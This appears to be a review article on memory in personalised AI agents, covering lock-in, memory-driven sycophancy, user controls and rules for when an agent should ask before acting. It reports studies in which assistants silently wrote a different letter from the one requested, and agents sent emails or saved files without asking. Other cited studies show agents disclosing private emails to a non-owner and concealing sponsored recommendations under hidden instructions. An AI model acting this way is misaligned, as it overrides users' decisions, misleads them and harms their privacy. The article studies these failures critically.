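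Some of this behaviour is easy to defend. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and a human assistant might well question it too. An apology is also natural in a letter asking someone to come back, so some of these additions might have appeared without any history.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the failures are harder to excuse. A founder spent ten turns working through a plan to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email informing the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included an email that reported this decision. Of the rest, 45 didn't include the email, and 36 included one with a different decision, such as pausing the listing or resuming it later.

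To see how such responses affect people, Yang ran an experiment with 360 participants in the United States. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to others. After a major investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant then gave one of six scripted responses:

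| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a different letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Questions the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Questions the decision without citing them | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Asks whether the user wants its view | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resists, citing the history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
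| Silently writes a letter that only suspends the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

Silent substitution was the worst of these for effective control. Participants sent a letter about as often as when the assistant complied, but it was usually the wrong one. They reported no extra pressure, rating the substituting assistant no higher than the compliant one for questioning their decision or trying to change their minds.

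It isn't clear how many of them objected. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 later said they wanted to cancel and 34 said they wanted to suspend. The letter may have changed some minds, or people may have adopted the decision in it afterwards, as in the choice blindness experiments. But even when the assistant complied, 43% ended up preferring suspension, so the participants evidently weren't very committed to cancelling. People might also read a letter about their own money more carefully.

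Citing the participant's earlier reasons had no detectable effect beyond that of questioning the decision. The rate of sending was 8.2 percentage points lower when the assistant cited them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 25.0 points lower to 9.3 points higher. An assistant that has no information about the user might therefore discourage people just as much by asking if they are sure.

Other features of the study also limit how far its results generalise. The experiment used one investment scenario, and participants could send the letter, request changes or hold it, but couldn't edit it themselves. In the tests with models, the history came from a single long conversation, so Yang didn't test memory carried between sessions. Substitution could be more harmful if the agent had permission to send letters, since the user couldn't read them first.

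### Mistaken beliefs stored as facts

Memory can also make an assistant too agreeable. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. Memory lets the effects outlast the conversation, so the traveller's mistake about Frankfurt can affect a booking months later, when she isn't thinking about connection times.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured this with a test called MIST. They took 598 questions about science, medicine and morality and generated a conversation for each, in which a simulated user expressed a plausible misconception. A model then answered the question with the full conversation, with notes from one of three commercial memory systems, or with neither. The researchers counted how many of the answers that were right without any history changed to the user's wrong answer. The results for GPT-5.2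 were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes did more harm than the conversations they came from, mainly because the assistant had often corrected the user but the memory systems tended to save the user's claim without the correction. Mem0's results on the moral questions were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. The effect on science and medicine questions was small, perhaps because GPT-5.2 had stronger grounds for rejecting a false claim. Each moral question had only two possible answers, and the "correct" one was whichever most people in an earlier survey had accepted.

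Xiang and colleagues found a larger effect on factual questions. In one of their examples, a user remembers learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered such questions correctly 74% of the time without memory, but 56% to 63% with the seven memory systems tested. Errors that matched the user's belief rose from 19% of answers to between 32% and 43%.

Even accurate memories can cause errors. *Memadapter* (2026) selected test cases in which every retrieved memory was true and relevant. Adding these memories reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong moved in the direction of the memory. For example, a user's preference for a particular laptop is relevant when an agent compares laptops, but it doesn't show that the laptop is the fastest.

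PersistBench reports the highest rates of sycophancy, with a median of 97.8%. These rates come from the same kind of search and three-answer rule as the leakage rates, so at the median the rate for single answers could be as low as 72%. That is still very high, but the researchers chose cases that made models fail.

All these tests use invented users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Profiles drawn from memory produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the problem also occurs in real conversations, although 38 people is a small sample.

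In most of these tests, researchers or separate memory software decided what to save. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own notes. They ran the 1,600 tasks in their benchmark, PASB, with 16 models on OpenClaw and a similar agent, Hermes-Agent. A simulated user makes a questionable claim in one conversation. The researchers then delete that conversation but keep the agent's notes, and ask three related questions in a new conversation.

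In one task, the user said that people should never discard belongings and should catalogue everything, a method the user called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as the user's preferred method. When later asked for a decluttering guide for new clients, it told them to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. The saved note may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that saves a claim may already be more inclined to accept it. The gap narrowed to 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task and to 25.3 when comparing runs with the same model and agent, so the note probably explains much of it. In 38.8% of all runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into a background fact. The notes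 also affected answers to questions on a different subject, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

Newer models did much better. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four developers, saving the claim raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. Better models seem to accept fewer bad claims, but the ones they save can still lead them to fail.

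### Why fixing one problem can worsen the other

Yang describes lock-in as a counterpart to sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to what the user is expressing now, while a locked-in assistant gives too much weight to what it has inferred from the past. This describes ordinary sycophancy well, but an agent whose sycophancy is caused by memory also gives too much weight to the past. Its stored information overrides evidence about the world, whereas in lock-in it overrides the user's request.

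An agent trained to follow the latest request, regardless of its history with the user, should withhold and alter fewer letters, but it will also be more likely to accept false assumptions in a request. For example, it would give the cyclist with the broken leg his bike maintenance plan. Training the agent to challenge users more should catch more of these mistakes, but the agent will probably also question more decisions that people have thought through. Reducing the influence of memory should help with both problems, but it makes the agent less well fitted to the user.

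Nobody seems to have measured both problems in one system, so the size of this trade-off is unknown. Part of it may be avoidable if agents treat wishes and facts differently. The traveller has the final say on whether she flies in the afternoon, but not on how long it takes to cross Frankfurt airport. If she asks for a 30-minute connection, the agent can warn her and then book whatever she decides, but it shouldn't book a longer one without telling her. This distinction won't settle every case, since "I'll be fine driving after a night flight" is partly a wish and partly a prediction. Warnings also have a drawback, since fewer people in Yang's experiment cancelled when the assistant merely offered its opinion.

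### How well the remedies work

Most proposed remedies reduce the influence of bad memories, but many of them also reduce the influence of useful ones:

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use memory cautiously (Xiang and colleagues) | Up to 31.6 points more accurate when memory conflicts with evidence | 13 to 21 points less accurate on personalised tasks |
| Retrieve only memories very similar to the request (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage falls from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failure to use helpful memories rises from 20% to 97% |
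| Have a second model select the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage falls from 50% to 31%, sycophancy hardly changes | Failure to use helpful memories rises from 19% to 27% |
| Replace short notes with summaries of the conversation (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy on moral questions falls from 41.0% to 12.8% | No loss on a memory test, but the summaries have no way to replace old information |
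| Firmly tell the agent not to save the claim (Mao and colleagues) | Reliance on the claim falls from 35.3% to 29.3% under Hermes-Agent | Effect on useful memories not measured |

The strict similarity threshold is hardly a remedy, because it makes the agent nearly useless for personalisation. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that removing memory altogether greatly reduced sycophancy but made answers much less accurate. Filtering memories preserved more accuracy. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance from a prompt refined automatically using examples of failures. The prompt tells the model to sort memories by relevance and not to treat the user's opinions as facts.

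Xiang and colleagues found that asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. The question doesn't specify what to check, and the misleading memory is still in the model's context when it answers again.

The summaries are more promising because they kept the assistant's corrections and scored slightly higher than Mem0's notes on a test of factual recall (75.7% against 73.6%). But they could make outdated preferences a bigger problem. Bensal and colleagues expect them to work less well as histories grow and old and new statements accumulate. A system that records why the traveller was wrong about Frankfurt may therefore fail to update her preferences after she has a baby.

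A correction also seems to work better before the agent has saved anything. In MIST, users who admitted a mistake during the original conversation largely prevented the problem. In PASB, the user retracted the claim after the agent had written its note, which reduced failures only from 36.3% to 33.6% for MiniMax-M3 under Hermes-Agent. Asking the agent to correct the note itself reduced them to 30.3%. The tests differ in other ways, but timing is a plausible explanation.

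Another approach is to store more information with each preference. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write records with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it is still current. An agent can then apply an order for oat milk to one delivery without changing later ones, and keep a withdrawn preference on record without using it to guide new choices. In principle this addresses all four causes of mismatch, since the evidence field could also show that a "fact" is only something the user once said.

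The results so far are modest. On a test of personalised questions, an agent based on Qwen3.5 answered 53.7% correctly with these records, compared with 48.9% for the best competing memory system and 56.9% with the full history. On VitaBench 2.0, it completed 13.1% of tasks on every one of four attempts, about the same as with the full history. The extra fields contributed little, since a version that wrote plain bullet points was only 1.3 points less accurate on the questions and completed 17.3% of the VitaBench tasks on all four attempts. Most of the improvement on the questions came from training the model to select what mattered for the current request. Lu and colleagues say their system still has particular trouble with preferences that users have withdrawn.

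## Who decides what the agent learns about its user?

Suppose the traveller's agent books a 7 a.m. flight and she cancels it. She has controlled one action, but the agent may still have the note "likes early flights" and book another next week. To prevent that, she needs control over the user model, which means being able to find out what it contains, correct it, and keep some things out of it.

A product can give users control over what an agent does without giving them much control over what it learns about them. Meta says that Muse shows people a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. As for what Muse has learned, its launch announcement says only that people can tell it to "forget" specific things. Users can do that only if they know or guess what Muse has learned.

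### What ChatGPT saved without a request

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined who decides what ChatGPT remembers. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories using their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them to the study. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories belonging to 65 of the users, or about 32 each.

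The researchers searched the message that triggered each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found an explicit request for only 84 memories (4%), and ChatGPT saved the rest without a detected request. The search would miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and perhaps requests in other languages, which 30 of the 65 users mainly wrote in. It might also count "which store sells hiking boots?" as a request because it contains "store". But even if the search missed four requests for every one it found, users would have asked for only about a fifth of the memories.

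OpenAI's policy allowed ChatGPT to save useful details unprompted, but not sensitive ones such as health or religion. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the saved memories and found that 7% contained information in the GDPR's specially protected categories. Users had asked for only 4% of all the memories, so ChatGPT probably saved some of the sensitive ones unprompted. The 7% figure is rough, because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time. About half of the memories described something about the user's mind, most often a wish or goal, which an agent would need to know to choose on the user's behalf.

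Most memories were grounded in what users had said. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since "likes early flights" and "dislikes early flights" share most of their words. The history also included earlier memories, so one wrong memory could make a later one look well supported. GPT-4o also judged whether each memory followed from the history, which is a better measure. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but isn't what the user said. The 9% would amount to about three doubtful memories for a typical user, though some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't receive.

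The study covers one product over one period, and ChatGPT has changed since. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, introduced in June 2026, that works in the background to build a picture of the user from many conversations. After a trip, for example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that the old list often became stale and relied on users to update it by hand. The new system saves users that work but also makes more of the decisions.

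### What users can see and change

The table compares the controls described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Meta's announcement of Muse.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | A summary that may omit details, and sources for some replies | A summary, for eligible users | A list of all saved topics | A record of actions, but no list of memories mentioned |
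| Edit | Correct the summary or saved memories | Rewrite the summary | Rewrite any topic | Not mentioned |
| Delete | Single items or whole chats | Single items or whole chats | Single topics or everything | Tell Muse to forget something |
| Switch off | Yes, but past chats remain | Yes, but what Gemini has learned remains | Pause memory and keep it, or reset and delete it | Not mentioned, but users can disconnect apps |

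The row on switching off Gemini's memory draws on Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Engadget also reported that the summary was available only to paying users in the United States at the time. Meta may offer more controls than its announcement mentions. Meta says its older assistant, the Meta AI app, has a memory menu where users can delete saved details.

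Claude's list seems the most useful for checking what an agent remembers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that the chatbot now shares one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. A user who updates her company's name in one therefore updates it in both. But a wrong conclusion from a casual chat can also affect the agent's work.

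Gemini's summary covers less of what its agent uses. Google's notice says that Tasks in Gemini also saves files on a remote computer, and that these can contain sensitive information from connected apps. Users clear these files in a separate menu. They also can't use Tasks unless they let Google save their chats to their account through the "Keep activity" setting.

These are the companies' own descriptions of how the controls should work. An independent test would have to change a memory and check whether the agent then acts differently.

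### Deleting a note, its source or its influence

Suppose the traveller once asked her assistant for advice after a panic attack on a long flight, and it saved the note "nervous flyer, prefers short flights". She has since got over her fear and wants the assistant to forget it. She could delete the note, delete the conversation it came from, or tell the assistant not to use the information. The effect of each depends on the product.

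Gemini users can stop Gemini from using a conversation to personalise its answers by deleting the conversation. In Claude, a note made from a conversation remains after the conversation is deleted. Anthropic's previous system removed deleted conversations from its memory summary, so a long-standing user could easily expect the note to be deleted too. In ChatGPT, a chat and a memory saved from it can each remain after the other is deleted. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for the same information.

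Connected apps make deletion slower. If the traveller also described the panic attack in an email, Google warns that deleting the email may not affect Gemini until days later. Disconnecting the email account doesn't delete her saved Gemini activity. To remove something Gemini got from a connected app, Google tells users to also delete every chat that contains it.

The companies may also keep copies for other purposes. OpenAI can hold logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, and Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. These copies matter for the user's privacy, but they shouldn't affect which flights the agent books.

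ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again", after which it refers to the topic less often but doesn't delete the source. In a conversation, that may be all the user wants. But an agent could stop mentioning a user's fear of flying and still book her short flights because of it.

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) separate permission to keep a memory, permission to use it in a given situation, and permission to mention it. They interviewed eight users of AI companions about memory. Some liked it when a companion used a memory without mentioning it. One praised a character that repeated a gesture from an earlier scene without saying that it remembered. This kind of use seems riskier in an agent that spends money, because users can't object to reasons they never see. Another participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, but the researchers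 point out that constant requests for permission would also be a burden.

Guo and colleagues propose prompting the model to check each memory and then ignore it, use it silently, mention it or ask first. Two language models judging the resulting replies preferred them by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points over 400 comparisons. The benefit was uncertain for the GPT and Claude models, and Guo and colleagues haven't tested whether users agree with the judges. The model may also fail to follow the prompt.

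The agent may still infer the preference from the traveller's past bookings, as with her early flights. She can find out only by testing the agent, for example by asking for flight suggestions several times before and after the deletion and seeing whether longer flights start to appear.

### Memory settings as a means of governing assistants

Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, argues that users' control over memory should be a way of governing AI assistants, not just a convenience. Users know their own circumstances best, so they are well placed to notice a harmful memory and decide how much risk to accept. They can also understand a memory more easily than a change to a model's weights or training data. Joshi doesn't claim that user control would be enough by itself, and also wants other safeguards and outside oversight.

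The argument is strongest where the harm depends on facts that only the user knows. One of Joshi's examples is an assistant that includes a user's medical disclosure in a work email, revealing a disability to their employer. The developer can't know whether the employer already knows about the disability.

Joshi found three main faults in the assistants of July 2025, and none has been fully fixed. The first was that when ChatGPT was asked what information it had about the user, its answer didn't fully match its list of saved memories. OpenAI now lets users inspect some of the sources behind an answer, but it acknowledges that the summary can omit details and the sources may not show everything that shaped a reply.

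The second fault was that saving a preference didn't make ChatGPT follow it. Joshi repeatedly told it to ask questions one at a time, and it saved several notes about this but still didn't do it reliably. OpenAI reports that its new system applies preferences better in the company's own tests. Leto and VitaBench 2.0 suggest that the problem is still common, since the models they tested often failed to act on preferences that were already in their input.

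The third was that users couldn't keep memories from different parts of their lives separate. This has improved. Claude has a separate memory for each project, and OpenAI describes a similar option for some workplace accounts. But these options separate memories by where a conversation took place, while Joshi wanted to separate them by subject, with rules such as using health information only for health advice. Claude's setting for sensitive topics comes closer, but a single switch covers health, religion, politics and several other subjects, and it controls what Claude stores, not when Claude uses what it has stored.

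Joshi may also overestimate how well people understand memory. Some ChatGPT users interviewed by Zhang and colleagues thought it lasted for only one conversation, and people who believe that would have no reason to open the settings.

### Saying in advance what to forget

Most of these controls require the user to find a memory after the assistant has saved it. Temporary chats avoid this, but she has to choose one before she starts, when she may not yet know she will say something private.

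Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tested standing rules as an alternative. They first asked 146 people to describe things they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. The 179 incidents fell into 15 categories, including some familiar from privacy law, such as health and finances, and others that were not, such as negative self-image and conflicts with friends or colleagues. The same subject could be harmless or sensitive depending on the detail. For example, someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so the incidents can't show how common that wish is.

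They then built FENCE, a filter that keeps chosen categories out of memory. It works like this:

1. The user chooses which of the 15 categories to protect. All of them are selected at the start.
2. A model classifies what the user writes in each conversation.
3. If the conversation contains something protected, the assistant can still use it to answer, but the system saves none of that conversation to memory.
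4. The conversation itself disappears after 24 hours, unless the user extends the period or relaxes the protection.

Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory manager on the same task, in varying order. They found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and said they had a clearer idea of what the system would remember. They liked making one decision at the start instead of dealing with one disclosure after another, and valued this more than any effort it saved.

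These results are mostly about perceived control. Participants filled in questionnaires after a roughly one-hour session with an invented scenario, and all of them had previously wanted an assistant to forget something. It would be useful to know how they felt after a few months, particularly if the filter had missed something or blocked something they needed.

FENCE would also need changes to suit a personalised agent. Its default settings protect identifying, financial, professional and family information, so an agent that used them could hardly remember the traveller's address or budget. It also blocks whole conversations, so if she mentioned her panic attack while planning a trip, the agent would lose her seat preference too. A filter that blocked single facts would keep more useful information but have more chances to make a mistake.

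### How much managing is worth the effort

People differ in how much of this work they want to do. In *Pros and cons of controllability*, Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002) had 18 people use a conference website that recommended events. In one version the recommendations updated automatically, in another the user controlled the updates, and a third didn't adapt at all. People responded very differently to the automatic and controlled versions, for reasons ranging from stable differences between people to unpredictable features of the situation. This was a small study of a much simpler system, but it suggests that no default will suit everyone, and that one person may want different amounts of control on different days.

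A rough calculation shows when checking a profile is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the share of notes that are wrong, $d$ the chance that the traveller spots a wrong one, and $L$ the time that a wrong note would cost her later. Reading a note is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves on average:

$$t < p \times d \times L.$$

Suppose 9% of her notes are wrong. That is the share GPT-4o rated as poorly supported in the ChatGPT study, although some of those may have been true. If she spots 80% of the wrong ones, and each would otherwise waste ten minutes of her time, reading a note saves her up to $0.09 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 0.72$ minutes on average, or about 43 seconds. She can read a short note much faster than that, so she should read them all once.

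Reading them all again is much less useful. After she has corrected the errors she spotted, only 1.8% of the notes are still wrong, and the limit falls to about 9 seconds per note. It is probably lower, because she has already overlooked these errors once. Constant checking therefore makes sense only for notes that could do serious harm if wrong, such as a passport detail that would stop her from boarding.

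A user's circumstances change and the agent keeps learning, so new errors appear. The most useful control may be a list of what has changed since the user last looked. Some products have parts of this. Claude displays a notice whenever it saves something on a sensitive topic that the user has allowed, and ChatGPT has a version history for saved memories on some plans. A list of changes is more necessary when the software continually rewrites a summary of the user, but it is also harder to produce, because one new sentence may combine several old facts.

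### What users can't change

Developers also decide what users can adjust. Anthropic doesn't let Claude save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. By default, Claude also leaves out health, religion and similar topics, but users can choose to include them. Google's Gemini, by contrast, may use sensitive information from past chats whenever its memory is on.

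Anthropic strictly limits what Claude saves about users. This protects them if someone else gets into their account, but it also makes the agent less well fitted to some of them. If the traveller lives abroad on a visa, her immigration status affects which trips she can safely take. She would have to mention it every time, and might forget. Claude does at least tell her when it refuses to save something, so she knows to repeat it.

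Users also can't switch everything off. With ChatGPT's memory off, OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. With Gemini's "Keep activity" off, Google still keeps chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may read some of them to protect Google, its users or the public. These exceptions concern safety more than personalisation, but many users probably assume the settings turn off more than they do.

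Sometimes someone other than the user has the final say over an agent's memory. Parents can manage memory settings for a linked teenager's ChatGPT account. On Claude's workplace plans, memory is off until the organisation's owner allows it, and an owner who later turns it off deletes everyone's memories at once. An employee who has spent months correcting what her work agent remembers about her could lose all of it this way. Owners can't view or edit an employee's individual memories, but administrators can export them.

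### Other parties that shape the agent

Even full control over the user model wouldn't give a user full control over the agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, compare AI agents with human ones such as lawyers and estate agents, who owe their clients loyalty under US law. Several parties shape an AI agent at once, however. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer writes its instructions and connects its tools, and the websites it visits supply text that can influence it.

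These parties' interests can differ from the user's. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when given hidden instructions to do so, and concealed the sponsorship. Cheong and colleagues also describe agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. A more accurate model of the user wouldn't have prevented either failure.

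Someone who runs OpenClaw can read its code, rewrite its instructions and choose a different model, so Cheong and colleagues go too far when they say that users can't observe or modify any of these influences. But few people have the skill or time to do this, and even those who do can't easily tell what a model learned in training.

Most users will find it hard to tell which influence caused a bad choice. Suppose the traveller's agent keeps suggesting the same expensive airline. Her profile might contain a wrong note, but the developer might also have a deal with the airline, or training data might have biased the model towards it. If she assumes her profile is at fault, she could edit it all evening without any effect. She could quickly check by asking for suggestions with personalisation turned off, as ChatGPT's temporary chats allow. If the airline still comes first, her profile probably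 isn't the reason.

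## When should a personalised agent act alone, and when should it ask?

Even a traveller who has corrected every note about herself will sometimes get a booking she doesn't want, because no profile covers every trip. Her agent therefore needs a rule for when to check with her first. Horvitz developed one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), while trying to combine the two approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had debated. His program, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

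LookOut picked whichever option had the highest expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A simplified version of the rule needs only three numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that the user wants the action, $C$ the cost of a wrong action, and $k$ the cost of interrupting her. Acting without asking loses $(1-p)C$ on average, so the agent should ask when

$$(1-p)\,C > k.$$

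Suppose the agent has found a non-refundable flight for £100 and is 95% sure that the traveller wants it. She would pay £1 to avoid an interruption. The expected loss from buying is $0.05 \times £100 = £5$, which is more than £1, so the agent should ask. It should buy without asking only if the probability $p$ that she wants the flight is above $1-k/C$, where $k$ is what she would pay to avoid an interruption and $C$ is the loss if she doesn't want the flight. Here that threshold is 99%. If she could cancel the ticket for £10, the expected loss would be 50p and the agent should book it without asking.

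Sometimes the agent should neither act nor ask. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the user wants an action, which would then be worth $B$ to her, and that answering a question costs her the equivalent of $k$. Asking gains her $pB$ on average, so the agent should keep quiet when $pB$ is less than $k$. If $k$ is £1, an airport lounge pass that would be worth £5 to a traveller is worth mentioning only if there is more than a 20% chance that she wants it.

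These costs differ between people and change during the day, so LookOut let users set the values or the probability thresholds themselves. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut also waited longer before making an offer when an email was longer, because people wanted to finish reading first. Companies can also reduce $k$. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark*, a July 2026 update added detail to the agent's requests for input and stopped it from alerting people's phones when they already had the task open.

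An agent can also do part of a task. When LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it opened the right week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the traveller's agent could fill in the booking form and stop before paying.

### Why a well-fitted agent also needs calibrated confidence

The rule works only if $p$ is accurate. Suppose the agent is right about 95% of flights but puts $p$ at 99.5%. It calculates an expected loss of £0.50 and buys the ticket, when the real expected loss is £5. The table shows what three agents would cost the traveller over 100 flights at £100 each.

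| Share of flights it gets right | Stated confidence | What it does | Cost over 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Asks every time | £100 in interruptions |
| 95% | 99.5% | Buys every time | £500 in wrong tickets |
| 98% | 99.5% | Buys every time | £200 in wrong tickets |

The third agent fits her better than the first, but it causes her twice the loss because it is overconfident. A better fit can therefore leave her worse off if the agent's confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

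An agent also needs to tell easy cases from hard ones. The first agent's confidence is calibrated, but it can't make this distinction, so it asks about every flight. Suppose it is right about 99.5% of her 80 routine trips and 77% of the 20 unusual ones, which is still 95% overall. If its confidence reflects this difference, it can book the routine trips by itself, at an expected cost of £40, and ask about the others for £20, which cuts the total from £100 to £60. Better fitting can reduce how many questions an agent needs to ask, as long as its confidence stays accurate.

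### Control when the agent asks only about risks

The rule implies that an agent should ask about risky actions and leave the user alone otherwise. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects people's control. In the study, 450 people in the United States each gave some real personal information, including things they didn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family trip.

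The experiment combined three levels of agent independence with three levels of data access, and each of the nine groups had 50 people. Some people approved every message, some approved only those a separate model flagged as sensitive, and the rest could only watch. The agent had access to all of the person's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none.

When the agent had all the information, people felt more in control if it asked only about flagged messages than if they approved every message, by 0.48 points on the questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people out. That may be true of agents in general but is a doubtful explanation here, because the agent wrote only five messages per person. People may instead have felt protected by an agent that stopped only when something was wrong.

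Having to approve every message didn't always feel worse. The share of people who felt in control was highest (86%) in the groups that approved every message from an agent with no sensitive information. It was lowest (42%) among people who could only watch an agent that had all the information.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether people noticed the leaks. Everyone whose agent had full access came across at least one message containing something they had marked as private.

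| | Approved every message | Approved flagged messages | Only watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed sensitive information | 31 of 50 (62%) | 34 of 50 (68%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Noticed it and removed at least one item | 30 of 50 (60%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking only about risks helped people identify leaks. The evidence is weak, because the gap between 68% with this approach and 62% with constant approval amounts to only three people. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly range from 13 points in favour of constant approval to 25 points in favour of asking only about risks.

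The people who only watched noticed nearly as many leaks as the others but could not stop them, so they had no effective control. Among those who could edit, only two more people removed something when they approved every message than when the agent asked selectively. Selective asking therefore raised perceived control, while effective control stayed about the same. That is still a good result, since selective asking interrupted people less.

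The method might do worse in ordinary use. The model that flagged messages missed about one in six that contained sensitive information, and an agent that asks only about flagged messages would send these without asking. Zhang and colleagues also replaced 11 participants who had leaks but never received a correct warning, which makes the method look more reliable than it was. The other people in the chat were AI characters, so no real colleague saw the sensitive information, and the study took about 15 minutes.

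### Regretting an action that went well

The expected-cost rule counts a loss only when the agent does something unwanted. But people may also object to an action they would have approved, because nobody asked them. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this "delegation regret".

In one study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning two days of work, and checking which file to submit for an assignment. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

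| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Twenty students asked OpenClaw to draft and send an email, and all of them objected when it sent the email without showing it to them first. The agent had arguably done what they asked. One student acknowledged having told it to send the message, but still expected a chance to review it. Asking an agent to do a task therefore doesn't necessarily give it permission to complete the last step without checking.

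Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want to be asked when an action can't be undone and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone don't make them want this. Their evidence is the submission task, which had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for approval. However, the agent only told the students which file to submit. If it had submitted the wrong file itself, they would probably have felt differently. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that only a new experiment could separate their effects.

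The email was also rated least successful, so some of the discomfort may have come from its quality. The schedule is a clearer example because OpenClaw's plans were useful, yet 8 of the 20 students said they were surprised that it also saved a file without telling anyone.

Delegation regret can be added to the rule. Let $R$ be how much the user minds not being asked, even if the agent does what she wanted. The agent should then ask when

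$$(1-p)\,C + R > k.$$

If $R$ is greater than $k$, the agent should ask even when it is certain to be right, so better predictions can't remove the need to ask. For these students, $R$ seems to be greater than $k$ for sending an email to a professor, but probably not for searching a folder.

### What people say they want to delegate

A larger survey also found that people want different amounts of help with different tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each participant read nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

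Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers, none of it in 16.0%, and part of it in the rest. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37 and mental health 1.51. Personal finance averaged 2.07, close to the midpoint, but people were divided, with 17.0% of answers in favour of handing over everything and 18.7% in favour of handing over nothing.

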